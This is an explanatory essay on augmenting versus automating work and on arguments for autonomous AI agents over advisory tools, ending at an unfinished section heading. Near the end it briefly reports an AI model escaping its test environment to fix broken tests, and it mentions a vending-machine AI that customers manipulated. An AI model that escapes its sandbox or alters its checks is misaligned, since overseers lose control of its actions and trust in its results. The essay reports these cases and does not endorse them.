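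Jordan said he worried more about the relations between labour and capital than about a machine deciding to take over, and that he wanted the technology to produce jobs. The 2025 paper gives one example of how it might. United Masters, a music company, uses machine learning to match musicians with brands that need songs, and pays the musician each time a brand uses their song. Jordan says the company has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and the system has created jobs. He sits on the company's board and advised on the design. He does not say how many of the musicians make a living from it.

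## The economic case for augmenting workers, and its critics

Jordan wanted machine learning to create jobs, but he did not explain why the usual kind of AI might fail to create them. Several economists have tried to explain this, starting from the pay workers can demand once a machine can do the same work.

### Bargaining power and the Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, argues that the Turing test of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, gave researchers and companies the wrong target. A machine that copies what people do is a substitute for them, and an employer who can buy one has less reason to pay a person. A machine that lets people do something they could not do before is a complement. The employer then needs both the machine and the worker, so the worker can bargain for a share of the output. For example,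 an employer will pay more for a labourer with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which Brynjolfsson takes as a sign that augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of the past two centuries.

Brynjolfsson accepts that a government could automate everything and share out the proceeds. But the people living on those payments would have nothing to withhold if the owners of the machines later decided to pay less. He compares this to free trade. Economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal once they had grown more powerful. The "trap" is a state in which people have lost their economic power and, with it, the political power they would need to recover it.

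Nobody can know everything needed to run even a medium-sized company, so companies have had to rely on many people who each know a part. Workers can't transfer ownership of what is in their heads. Economists who study incomplete contracts (agreements that cannot cover every eventuality) have shown that people gain bargaining power by controlling an asset that others need, and a worker's know-how is often such an asset. Once a company has put that know-how into software, the company can own the know-how, copy it and collect it in one place.

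Brynjolfsson names three groups who find building machines that copy people attractive. Researchers find existing human skills convenient to work on because people have already shown that the tasks are possible and useful. Managers can give one task to a machine, compare the results before and after, and leave the rest of the business unchanged. Labour is also the biggest cost in most companies, and many investors like a business that can grow without hiring.

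Brynjolfsson thinks managers who do this are aiming too low. In his first example, the mythical inventor Daedalus automates every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick. The Greeks have plenty of leisure and clay pots, but nothing like modern medicine. In the second, Jeff Bezos replaces the cashiers in ordinary bookshops with robots and saves a little money, whereas the real Amazon reinvented the bookshop. This shows that redesigning a business can be worth more than replacing its workers with machines, but it is an odd argument for augmenting workers, because the people who gained new abilities were mainly customers. Brynjolfsson does not discuss what happened to the booksellers.

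Policy-makers are the third group, mostly because of taxes. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none, and points out that the second brings in much less tax. This comparison is weaker than it looks, since the first company pays wages on top of its profits and so creates more income to tax. The bias is easier to see in a single hiring decision. Say a worker would do a job for $80,000 in take-home pay, and taxes bring the employer's cost to $100,000. A machine that does the job equally well costs $90,000 and bears no such tax. The employer buys the machine, although the worker would have done the job for less. (The figures are invented.)

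Brynjolfsson doubts that officials could define in advance which technologies augment people, because most both augment and automate, and the result depends on how companies use them. He would therefore have governments tax labor and capital more evenly, pay for training, and let companies find the augmenting uses, much as a carbon tax lets them find ways to pollute less.

### Five kinds of technology

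In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson went further than Brynjolfsson and tried to identify which technologies are good for workers. They call a technology pro-worker if it can "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They write that expertise commands high pay only if somebody needs it and it is scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep traffic from colliding, but in the United States the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days at most, while learning air traffic control takes years.

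They sort technologies into five kinds, with electrical work supplying most of the examples.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
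| Expertise-levelling | A blood-oxygen meter that a technician can read without a doctor or laboratory | Up for newcomers, possibly down for those already doing the work | Ambiguous |
| Task-creating | Fibre optics and networked buildings, which need new kinds of installation | Up | Yes |

A better hand tool doesn't count as good for the person using it, because prices can fall. An electrician who installs 10 metres of cable an hour at $5 a metre earns $50 an hour. With a faster tool she installs 20 metres. If competition brings the price down to $3, she earns $60 an hour, but if it falls to $2, she earns $40. (These prices are also invented.) Customers gain in both cases.

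"Labour-augmenting" is therefore a narrower and less flattering term than intelligence augmentation. Licklider wanted the computer to take over the plotting and looking-up that filled his day, which would have made him faster at work he already did. Under this scheme, the effect on scientists' pay is uncertain. Acemoglu and his co-authors quote Licklider's hope for a partnership of brains and machines and say they share it, but they judge such partnerships partly by their effect on wages, a standard he never mentioned.

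Automation lowers the value of a skill by supplying it cheaply. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed the word processor, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened to devalue their skill at storytelling. Automation also moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the share of income that goes to labour. In US manufacturing, that share fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

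New tasks have the opposite effect, and the three economists think they are the main reason two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share towards zero. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, and wages recovered only when railways, new factories and offices needed people who could do work that nobody had done before. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940.

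Even so, "unambiguously" is too strong for this category. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly warehousing and delivery jobs that paid little because almost anybody could learn them. Acemoglu and colleagues class such jobs as closer to "more work" than "new work", which protects their claim by excluding new jobs that pay badly. They also report that new work after 1980 appeared largely in professional, technical and managerial occupations, so it did little for the clerks and machine operators whose jobs had disappeared. New tasks can raise the total demand for expertise without helping the people automation has hurt.

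### Three tools for a mechanic

The paper illustrates how much depends on design with three imaginary AI products for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, and their median pay was $79,000.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair. It keeps a human in the loop, but only for their eyes and hands. Airlines would no longer need to pay for mechanics' expertise, so wages would fall even if airlines hired more mechanics.

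A trained mechanic uploads photographs, readings and notes to the Assistant, which asks questions, recommends tests and procedures, fills in the regulatory paperwork and generates practice cases. With its help, mechanics can take on rarer and more difficult faults. But novices can also take on work that airlines used to reserve for veterans, so veterans might lose some of the extra pay they get for experience.

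Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and then supports them in the job. It is the only one of the three that the economists call unequivocally pro-worker, because it prepares people for work that almost nobody yet does. They admit that this won't last, since in a few years those trainees will be the veterans and "Liftoff II" might bring in many new competitors. They write that this worries them less, because most people dislike competition and pro-worker AI can't change that.

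Real products are harder to classify. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has a tool that drafts maintenance reports for its engineers and has reportedly halved the time the reports take. The economists expect it to raise demand for engineers, but they have no wage data. They tentatively approve of a search tool at the US patent office, provided it lets examiners make deeper comparisons and not just work faster. They also compare two phone-based systems for managing low-paid workers, one for cleaners with disabilities and the other for Amazon's delivery drivers, and guess that the technology is much the same. They call only the first potentially pro-worker, because its makers designed it to support workers' autonomy, while the second appears to be designed for control. They can't say whether employers will end up using the first for control too.

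The paper's fullest evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform. Riders there often have to phone customers to get into a building, which put riders with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. The platform added a chatbot that turned their text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in customer reviews closed, and these riders went on to outperform the others, probably because they had more experience. The chatbot is a good example of augmentation in Engelbart's sense, but it created no new task. It helped these riders compete for deliveries that others were already making, which is close to what the paper elsewhere calls expertise-levelling.

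The fifth example, a system that helps teachers regroup pupils by what each finds difficult, doesn't exist yet. The paper introduces all five as in the field, at least as prototypes, and mentions only in an endnote that the authors and others are still developing this one.

### Why a helper can afford mistakes

Acemoglu and colleagues argue for keeping human experts even if AI can behave like one, because a tool that replaces a person must be almost flawless almost all the time, while one that helps a person can be useful despite many faults. A spreadsheet that made up figures would be unacceptable, and so was the AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away a PlayStation. A stethoscope misses many problems, but a doctor still diagnoses better with one than without it. Unlike older software, which follows fixed rules, AI learns from examples and improvises. The economists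 conclude that this makes it less trustworthy alone and more valuable when it works with a person.

Suppose, for example, that a mechanic needs an hour to diagnose a fault, or 10 minutes to check a diagnosis proposed by software that is right 80% of the time. If an airline followed every proposal without checking it, one aircraft in five would get the wrong repair. If the mechanic checks every proposal and starts from scratch when it is wrong, the average diagnosis takes 22 minutes and the repairs are as good as they would be without the software.

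But the calculation assumes that the mechanic catches every mistake. If she approves half of the wrong proposals, one aircraft in ten gets the wrong repair, which may well be worse than she would have done alone. The comparison with a stethoscope leaves out this difficulty, because a stethoscope gives the doctor another piece of evidence, whereas an AI adviser often gives a conclusion with plausible reasons, and somebody has to know enough to reject it when it is wrong. The economists do cite studies in which people and AI together did worse than one of them alone, and they want public money for research on better designs.

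The other half of the argument is also too broad. A machine that replaces workers only has to be good enough for the job, at a price that makes up for its mistakes, and the workers make mistakes too. That standard is easy to meet for a rough translation of a hotel review. Near the beginning of their paper, the three economists say AI will likely automate many core roles in translation, coding and medical diagnosis. The argument for keeping experts is still sound where errors are expensive, checking is quick, and the machine is less reliable than the experts. It weakens as the machine improves, which the economists allow for when they call the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craft workers unsuited to full automation "at least at present".

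### Are firms buying the wrong tools?

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why the market would produce too few useful tools for workers. They need to explain this because such tools ought to be profitable, so economists expect somebody to sell them.

The most developed argument concerns what economists call rents, meaning pay above what workers could get elsewhere. Suppose a company with a hit product pays its technicians $80,000 a year because they are hard to replace, while their next-best job pays $50,000. A machine that could do the work costs $70,000 a year per technician. By automating, the company saves $10,000 and the technician loses $30,000. Society uses $70,000 worth of machinery to free a worker whose labor is worth $50,000 elsewhere, which wastes $20,000. These figures are hypothetical, and the conclusion does not depend on them. Acemoglu and his colleague Pascual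 Restrepo support it with evidence that firms aim automation at tasks that earn high rents. Managers may also automate to weaken a union.

Developers also have reasons to favor automation over augmentation. The big AI companies already know how to sell automation to businesses, and start-ups build what those companies will buy. Workers may resist a tool that requires them to learn new skills. The paper also describes AI researchers as gripped by an ideology that puts AGI, which it takes to mean machines exceeding all human capabilities, above every other goal. In Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026), Acemoglu said that a "replacing humans agenda" had taken hold among AI researchers, with help from science fiction.

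The evidence that these market failures produce too little pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes and an "informal assessment". In the abstract published with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, they write that the failures "lead to systematic underinvestment". In the abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, they write more cautiously that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits their evidence better.

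They propose nine policies. The most practical starts with health care and schools, where the government pays for 43% of US health spending and 92% of spending on schools. It could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, then pay for tools that meet them. Electronic health records offer a precedent. After a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties, their use rose from about 10% of US hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. The government would need more AI experts of its own to do this well, and building that expertise is another of the nine policies. The others are research grants, prize competitions, more equal taxes on labour and capital, stricter competition policy, a voice for workers, payment for people whose work trains AI, and looser licensing rules.

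The licensing proposal would conflict with the position of the American Medical Association, which wants AI to augment doctors but has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do. A good diagnostic tool could enable nurse practitioners to do even more of that work.

At the paper's launch, Acemoglu said that government could not steer AI alone and that industry researchers would have to change their priorities, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026). The paper offers little on how to bring about that change, and notes that it was written by economists, not philosophers.

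### Gans's objections

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, said within a week of the paper's release that he was "very much annoyed" by it. He thinks the definition of pro-worker contains a paradox. A pro-worker technology must expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because few people have it. A tool that gives many people a rare ability expands what they can do but lowers the price of that ability.

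The paper addresses more of this criticism than Gans acknowledges. Its account of wages includes scarcity from the beginning, and it puts levelling tools in a separate "ambiguous" category because they benefit some workers and harm others. That label refers to the effect on workers as a group, and the paper says that a technology outside its definition of "pro-worker" may still be good for society. It favours looser licensing even though this would expose doctors and lawyers to competition. But only task-creating technology escapes the paradox completely, and only while no one is already experienced in the new task. Whether a technology is "pro-worker" therefore depends on when it is assessed, which makes the category an awkward target for a law or grant programme.

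Gans's second objection is that education levels expertise too. When few people could read and write, those few did very well, and mass schooling ended their advantage. He has never heard anybody call universal education bad for workers, and he doesn't believe these three professors think it is. The paper doesn't answer this objection. The professors could say that schooling was worth it even though it hurt some scribes, but they would then be judging by something broader than the value of existing expertise.

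Brynjolfsson's essay offers a better answer, though he was not writing about Gans. Somebody who learns to read can take that skill to another employer, while somebody who depends on a levelling tool may lose the ability when the employer cancels the subscription. The two workers can have the same measured output but very different bargaining positions. This would favour tools that teach, such as the mechanics' Assistant with its practice cases, over tools that only give instructions.

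Gans also asks what the market fails to price. Economists could point to pollution in the case of fossil fuels, but he finds no obvious link between a specific failure and the AI proposals, which he calls a "laundry list". This criticism is unfair to two of them. Equal taxes are the natural remedy if taxes make a machine look cheaper than it is, and competition policy at least addresses the cause if start-ups build only what a few giant companies will buy. He is right about several of the others, such as building AI expertise in government, which might be good ideas whether or not firms automate too much. The rents argument identifies a failure, but none of the nine policies directly addresses it, and nobody has shown how large the loss is.

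*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with Gans and adds that officials lack the knowledge to pick technologies. Cash machines, for example, were expected to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Brynjolfsson had already conceded much of this, which is why he preferred broad incentives to a list of approved inventions. The post's claim that higher wages "will eventually follow" from productivity is weaker, because in nineteenth-century Britain they rose too late to help most weavers.

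### The taxi driver and the map

Gans was already disputing the case for augmentation before that paper appeared. In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that software that automates one person's skill often augments someone else, so an engineer who tries to copy people may benefit workers more than one who tries to help them.

The critics' best example is London's taxi drivers. Since 1865 drivers have had to memorise the city's streets to pass a test called the Knowledge, and most spend three or four years preparing for it. Navigation software then gave anybody with a phone the same ability to find a route. It did nothing that a good driver couldn't do, so by Brynjolfsson's standard it was the wrong kind of technology. But millions of people could already drive and lacked only knowledge of the streets. Together with an app to find passengers, the software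 let them enter the trade.

The three economists put this into a model, adapted from one of Acemoglu's. A job consists of two tasks, and output is whichever is smaller:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Here y₁ is navigation and y₂ is driving, so a driver who can't find the address produces nothing, however well she drives. Everybody can drive, but only some people can navigate. If software takes over navigation, each person can spend the whole shift driving. However, some output is lost because one person no longer handles both tasks, and the software costs money.

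Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 trained drivers and 200 untrained ones. A trained driver earns $100 a shift. The untrained ones aren't worth hiring as drivers and earn $60 at other work. With the software, each of them could in principle bring in $200 by driving for the full shift. Splitting the tasks reduces that to $120, a 40% loss, and the software costs 30% of the remainder, leaving $84.

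| | Before the software | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of each trained driver | $100 | $84 |
| Pay of each untrained driver | $60 | $84 |
| Total pay of all 300 | $22,000 | $25,200 |

The trained drivers lose, everybody else gains, workers as a whole earn more, and pay is more equal. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call this outcome a Turing Transformation. It depends on there being untrained drivers who could enter the trade. Without them, the same software would have produced a Turing Trap. The software would not have been worth buying, since $84 is less than $100, but employers could still have threatened to buy it to push down the trained drivers' pay.

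The table assumes that drivers keep everything left after paying for the software. If the platform that connects them with passengers keeps most of it, their pay could drop back towards the $60 they could earn elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues admit that this is an open question.

Employment figures in the 2026 pro-worker paper provide a rough check. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from 288,971 in 2000 to 780,371 in 2018. (The main text describes this as a rise of around 60%, but the figures give 170%.) Their average earnings fell from 67% of the national average to 55%. Multiplying the number of drivers by their relative earnings shows that drivers as a group earned about 2.2 times as much in 2018, relative to the average worker's pay, as in 2000. This fits the Transformation. The figures don't show that navigation software caused the change, since the period began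 long before ride-hailing, and they leave out drivers' costs, such as fuel and the car. The newcomers also couldn't expect to keep the benefit for ever, because driverless taxis automate the second task as well, which in the model leaves no work for either group.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give more examples, including a call centre, studied by Brynjolfsson and other economists, where software suggested replies and the least productive staff gained most. They also argue that augmenting people can widen inequality. The personal computer, which the journalist John Markoff traces to Engelbart's laboratory, let people do much that they could not do unaided. But it mostly helped people who were already well paid and well educated, while clerks and bookkeepers lost work to it. The internet followed a similar pattern. The three economists concede that others would classify both technologies as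 automation, and they regard that as part of their point. They want engineers to look for the skills that earn unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people use those skills.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to protect workers by choosing augmentation over automation, but less of a problem for Brynjolfsson's worry about power. A hundred thousand drivers who depend on one company's map and app may earn more than before and still have less power than a few thousand drivers who had memorized the streets.

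AI can widen pay gaps even when it automates no tasks. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model AI that only helps people with their work, and find that its effect on inequality depends on how many of them have the skills to use it. In one of their models, a larger supply of people with AI expertise increases the productivity gain and reduces the harm to equality, which is an argument for training workers to use AI, whichever kind companies build.

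### From helper to replacement and back

All these economists treat a tool as either augmenting or automating work at a given moment, even when they disagree about who benefits. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, consider tools over time and argue that augmenting a task sometimes makes it possible to automate it later. They were responding to three popular business books that advised managers to augment rather than automate.

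JP Morgan Chase wanted software to help assess job candidates. Experienced recruiters spent a year working with the system to identify what predicted good performance at the bank and to discard predictors that were misleading or unfair. When the model seemed robust, the bank automated the assessment. At Symrise, a fragrance company, master perfumers worked with an AI system on a database of 1.7 million fragrances. They confirmed some of the connections it found between customers and ingredients, rejected others and added their own. After two years, the company let the system generate new formulas by itself.

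The perfumers still have work to do. They tell the system what the customer wants, choose among its formulas and work with it to refine the one they pick, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. Automating one task turned the tasks before and after it into joint work. Raisch and Krakowski also expect automated tasks to return to joint work. If the bank starts to need people with data-science skills, which did not appear in its old staff records, recruiters will have to rebuild the model with the machine.

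They warn against relying on automation or augmentation alone. A company that automates everything loses the people who would know how to change the process. One that insists on augmentation pays for slow, uncertain projects and may respond to failure by spending more on them. They advise managers to use both and to keep a person responsible for the whole process.

Raisch and Krakowski give two cases of companies moving from augmentation to automation, both taken from press reports. Their claim that companies then move back to augmentation is mostly a prediction. They base it partly on the limits of machines at the time, which could not, for example, apply what they had learnt in one task to another. Large language models have since overcome much of that limit, so companies may need people to rebuild their systems less often than Raisch and Krakowski expected.

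When Symrise's perfumers were most plainly augmented, their judgment was also passing into software that the company could use without them. Schneider Electric's assistant for engineers likewise learnt from engineers' reports. A worker can't tell from what such a tool does today whether it will keep helping her or eventually replace her. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have this problem in mind when they call for laws that would give workers some ownership of the expertise that AI learns from them. A perfumer with a claim on the finished model would still have bargaining power after the company stopped asking for her ideas.

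## The case for building systems that work on their own

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want machines that leave people something valuable to do. Others think engineers should aim for systems that do a whole job without anyone approving each step. Their four main arguments are that a general intelligence would solve the problems augmentation addresses and many others, that human review takes time and money, that systems that only give advice tend to turn into agents anyway, and that full automation is both unavoidable and good. These claims don't depend on each other, so a hospital manager could agree that reviewers cost too much and have no opinion on whether full automation is unavoidable or good.

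### One machine for many problems

Brendan McCord was one of only two commentators in 2019 whom Jordan counted as disagreeing with his framing. McCord is an entrepreneur who, according to Brookings, helped write the US Defense Department's AI strategy and founded its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He doubted that researchers had any model for intelligence other than the human mind, because he found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be". Jordan replied with his Martian example, but he also called human-imitative AI a grand and worthy enterprise. He objected to making it the main goal and to expecting thinking computers to solve everybody's problems.

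The leading laboratories expect something close to that. For years DeepMind summed up its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Only OpenAI's aim requires autonomy. A company could sell DeepMind's general problem-solver purely as an adviser, but a system that waits for a person's approval would not meet OpenAI's definition, however clever it was.

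Critics describe the industry in much the same terms. In *How AI Fails Us*, which Jordan co-wrote, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) describe the "dominant vision" of AI as one of large autonomous systems that outperform people. They object that this vision treats intelligence as something a machine has by itself, when intelligence is social. Unger and Narayanan (2026) write in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that Silicon Valley's main programme for AI aims almost entirely to automate human labour.

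General-purpose models are the best evidence for the laboratories' side. When Jordan published his essay in 2018, translation, web search and help for programmers were separate products with separate engineering teams. By 2026 a single large language model could translate a letter, track down a source and write a program, although nobody had designed it specifically for translation or search. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued in 2019 that general methods with more computing power keep beating methods that rely on specialists' knowledge. Translation and search were Jordan's own examples of augmentation, so researchers pursuing general ability delivered two of the things he wanted.

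Coding is a less clear success for general intelligence than it looks. Unger and Narayanan point out that programmers had published a huge number of projects online, recording each step and revision. Lawyers, doctors and most scientists have no such public record of how they work. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which companies trained models to produce finished programs that no person could read. They think such models would have replaced programmers instead of amplifying their abilities. If they are right, models work well with programmers partly because programmers had already arranged their work so that other people could follow it.

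The evidence also covers only some of the problems Jordan cared about. A model can translate a letter using only the letter and what it has learnt about the two languages, but it can't use the same method to find out which of Jordan's drivers are in a hurry. A more intelligent model might design a better market for road space, but people would still make the choices in it.

The record since 2018 supports building general models and counts against Jordan's suggestion that doing so would distract from useful tools. It doesn't show that the models should work alone. A person who asks for a translation, for example, can still compare two versions and choose the politer one.

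### What a reviewer costs

The argument from cost needs no theory of intelligence. Suppose an insurer's software settles claims and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer costs $15 a claim and catches 60% of the errors. (All the figures in this example are invented.) With p for the error rate, L for the loss from each error, r for the price of a review and c for the share of errors the reviewer catches, the average cost per claim is:

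without review: p × L

with review: r + (1 − c) × p × L

When an error costs $500, relying on the software alone costs the insurer an average of $10 a claim. Reviewing every claim costs $19, made up of $15 for the reviewer and $4 for the errors the reviewer misses. When an error costs $5,000, relying on the software costs $100 a claim and reviewing costs $55. Review saves money when the average loss it prevents per claim is greater than the reviewer's $15, which here means when an error costs more than $1,250.

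People who favour autonomy can point out that this threshold rises as the software improves. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, review only breaks even on the $5,000 claims, and below 0.5% the insurer does better without it. The reviewer may also introduce errors. Suppose she catches the same 60% of errors but overturns 1% of correct decisions. If the software's error rate is still 2%, those reversals add $49 to the average cost of a $5,000 claim, bringing it to $104, slightly more than with no reviewer.

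Keeping a person in the loop also limits how fast a system can work. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, written mainly in the late 2010s, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process speeds up when one of its steps gets faster. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the decision. If software drafts a report in eight minutes and a person checks it in two, making the software ten times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 2.8, and the person then accounts for more than 70% of it. The faster the software, the more a company gains by removing the person, and Gwern thinks the company may even accept software that is worse in other ways.

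Scale adds to the pressure to build systems that work on their own. Gwern describes the US Air Force struggling to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and reports signs that operational demands were leading those pilots to approve decisions without properly reviewing them.

The best reply to all this is that the insurer can have the reviewer check only the riskiest claims. Suppose the software can pick out the riskiest tenth of claims, and that tenth contains 70% of its errors. If the reviewer sees only those, review costs an average of $1.50 a claim and catches 42% of all errors.

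| Average cost per claim | Error costs $500 | Error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $10.00 | $100.00 |
| Review of every claim | $19.00 | $55.00 |
| Review of the riskiest tenth | $7.30 | $59.50 |

On small claims, this policy does better than both other policies. On large ones, it comes close to full review and takes a tenth of the reviewer's time. It depends on the software identifying which of its answers are doubtful. Jordan's complaint about AlphaFold was that nothing in its output indicated the error.

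The formula also leaves out mistakes that happen together. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent many unintended orders and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* treats this as unsurprising, since no high-speed trading firm could keep many people in its loops and stay profitable. But an automatic limit could have prevented most of the loss without anyone having to approve each trade. It could have stopped the program after the first few million dollars in losses and left a person to decide whether to restart it, with almost no loss of speed on ordinary days.

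Sometimes the agent is slower than the person checking its work. Unger and Narayanan complain that some agents are too slow to work with, and compare them to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes to think whenever somebody asks a question. If an agent takes that long, a two-minute check by a person adds little to the wait.

A final difficulty is that the company making a decision may not bear the whole loss from a mistake. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim may lose a $500 customer while the customer loses a $5,000 operation. The insurer will then skip reviews that would be worth paying for if it bore the whole loss. The arithmetic is therefore a good guide to what companies will do, but not to what they should do unless L includes everyone's losses. With that correction, the case for delegation is strong when mistakes are reversible and cause small losses. It is weak when the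 losses are large, where the argument that a helper can make more mistakes than a replacement and still be useful continues to apply.

### Tools that turn into agents

Gwern's essay replied to a proposal from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned about machines vastly more intelligent than people. The institute expected such a machine to pursue its own goal, and wanted to work out beforehand how to make that goal "Friendly", or compatible with what people want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the charity, partly because he thought it had neglected a safer kind of machine.

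Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of what he called a tool. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. The tool then summarises the result for a person, while the agent carries out the action. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can make the program display the answer without acting on it. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software and probably with an AGI too.

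Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an "oracle", an AI with goals of its own that its makers confine and allow only to answer questions. An oracle might have reasons to mislead its keepers. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to do so, because it isn't instructed to bring about any result in the world. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but a person could look at its reasoning and the alternatives before acting.

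Karnofsky's proposal was about safety, and it requires less of the user than intelligence augmentation does. A driver who compares three routes and a driver who follows every direction are both using a tool in his sense, though only the first is thinking much.

Karnofsky had already answered two of the main objections. One was that a tool would need to act to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had, take a few simple actions that its makers knew to be safe, such as running a web search, and otherwise recommend what data to collect next. People could give it more freedom in one field at a time, once they saw that their checks in that field no longer caught problems. The other objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness,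 so security measures were needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

Gwern thinks there is strong pressure to build agents rather than tools that only give advice. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and most would rather not have to drive. Investors would rather have the profits from a trade than advice about a price that will change within microseconds, before they can act on it. A tool leaves its user with work to do, so a competitor can always offer a system that does that work too.

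Gwern's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look at learns faster. For example, a laboratory might want to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a component fails. Getting within a degree takes on the order of 1,000 tests at random temperatures, but only 10 if each test halves the remaining range. In general, choosing examples can reduce the number needed to reach an error of ε from something proportional to 1/ε to something proportional to log(1/ε). Gwern cites this result for a simple problem of the same kind, and the savings on harder problems vary.

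For some skills, a fixed set of data may contain almost nothing useful. Gwern's example is a robot arm learning to grip an object from recordings of random movements. If a grip takes ten correct movements in a row, and a random movement is right one time in ten, random attempts will succeed once in ten billion tries. An arm that gets credit for each correct movement, and builds on what has worked so far, could learn the sequence in about a hundred tries. These numbers are illustrative, but AlphaGo is a real example. It reached a professional standard by predicting moves from recorded human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

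*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds a short proof. An agent can always choose to only give advice, which makes it a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares the best possible systems, but a hospital has to choose between actual ones, and an agent that is able to leave a prescription alone may still change it when it shouldn't.

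The strongest objection to the argument about learning is that it uses "action" for very different things, from choosing which photograph to study next to selling a million shares. Most of Gwern's technical examples, such as picking training data, deciding how long to work on a hard question, and adjusting a neural network's settings, are closer to choosing a photograph. A diagnostic program could do all of these and still hand its conclusion to a doctor. The argument holds where people can only gain the relevant knowledge by acting in the world, as with gripping or negotiating. In many other cases, it supports giving systems more freedom during training but has little bearing on whether they should need approval afterwards.

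Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputed the economic part of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that tools for narrow fields would win in the market despite the benefits of agency. A company can test a narrow tool thoroughly for one job. Whether that outweighs the convenience of giving the entire job to one agent depends partly on how much work people must do to connect the tools, and agents can now do some of that work.

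Language models have since made Karnofsky's distinction between calculating and acting less clear. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learnt by predicting the next word in a fixed collection of text. It took no actions during training, but it could imitate people who make plans and act on them. Gwern had thought the danger of agency inside a tool was mostly theoretical until seeing how well GPT-3 did this. A programmer can turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to a web browser or command line and feeding the results back to it. Karnofsky was right that acting is a separate step from answering, but that also means anyone with access to the model can add it.

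The tool itself might recommend that its owner let it act on its own. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources its owner has. The AI is one of those resources, and possibly the most capable. The grocery program described earlier would soon recommend that it do the ordering, because that is probably the most efficient shopping plan for a busy household. The cook can refuse, but the advice would be honest and quite possibly correct.

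Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute Karnofsky was criticising, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. A page on the book's website, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, argues that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The page also gives a simpler reason to expect agents, which is that laboratories are trying to build them because customers want them.

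Gwern was right about that pressure, since companies now sell agents. But Karnofsky's claim that tools would be safer and Gwern's claim that people would not stick to them can both be true. If they are, the main problem becomes the security measures that Karnofsky mentioned only briefly. Somebody would have to stop companies from adding a step that is cheap, profitable and popular with their customers.

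### Mechanize and the inevitable

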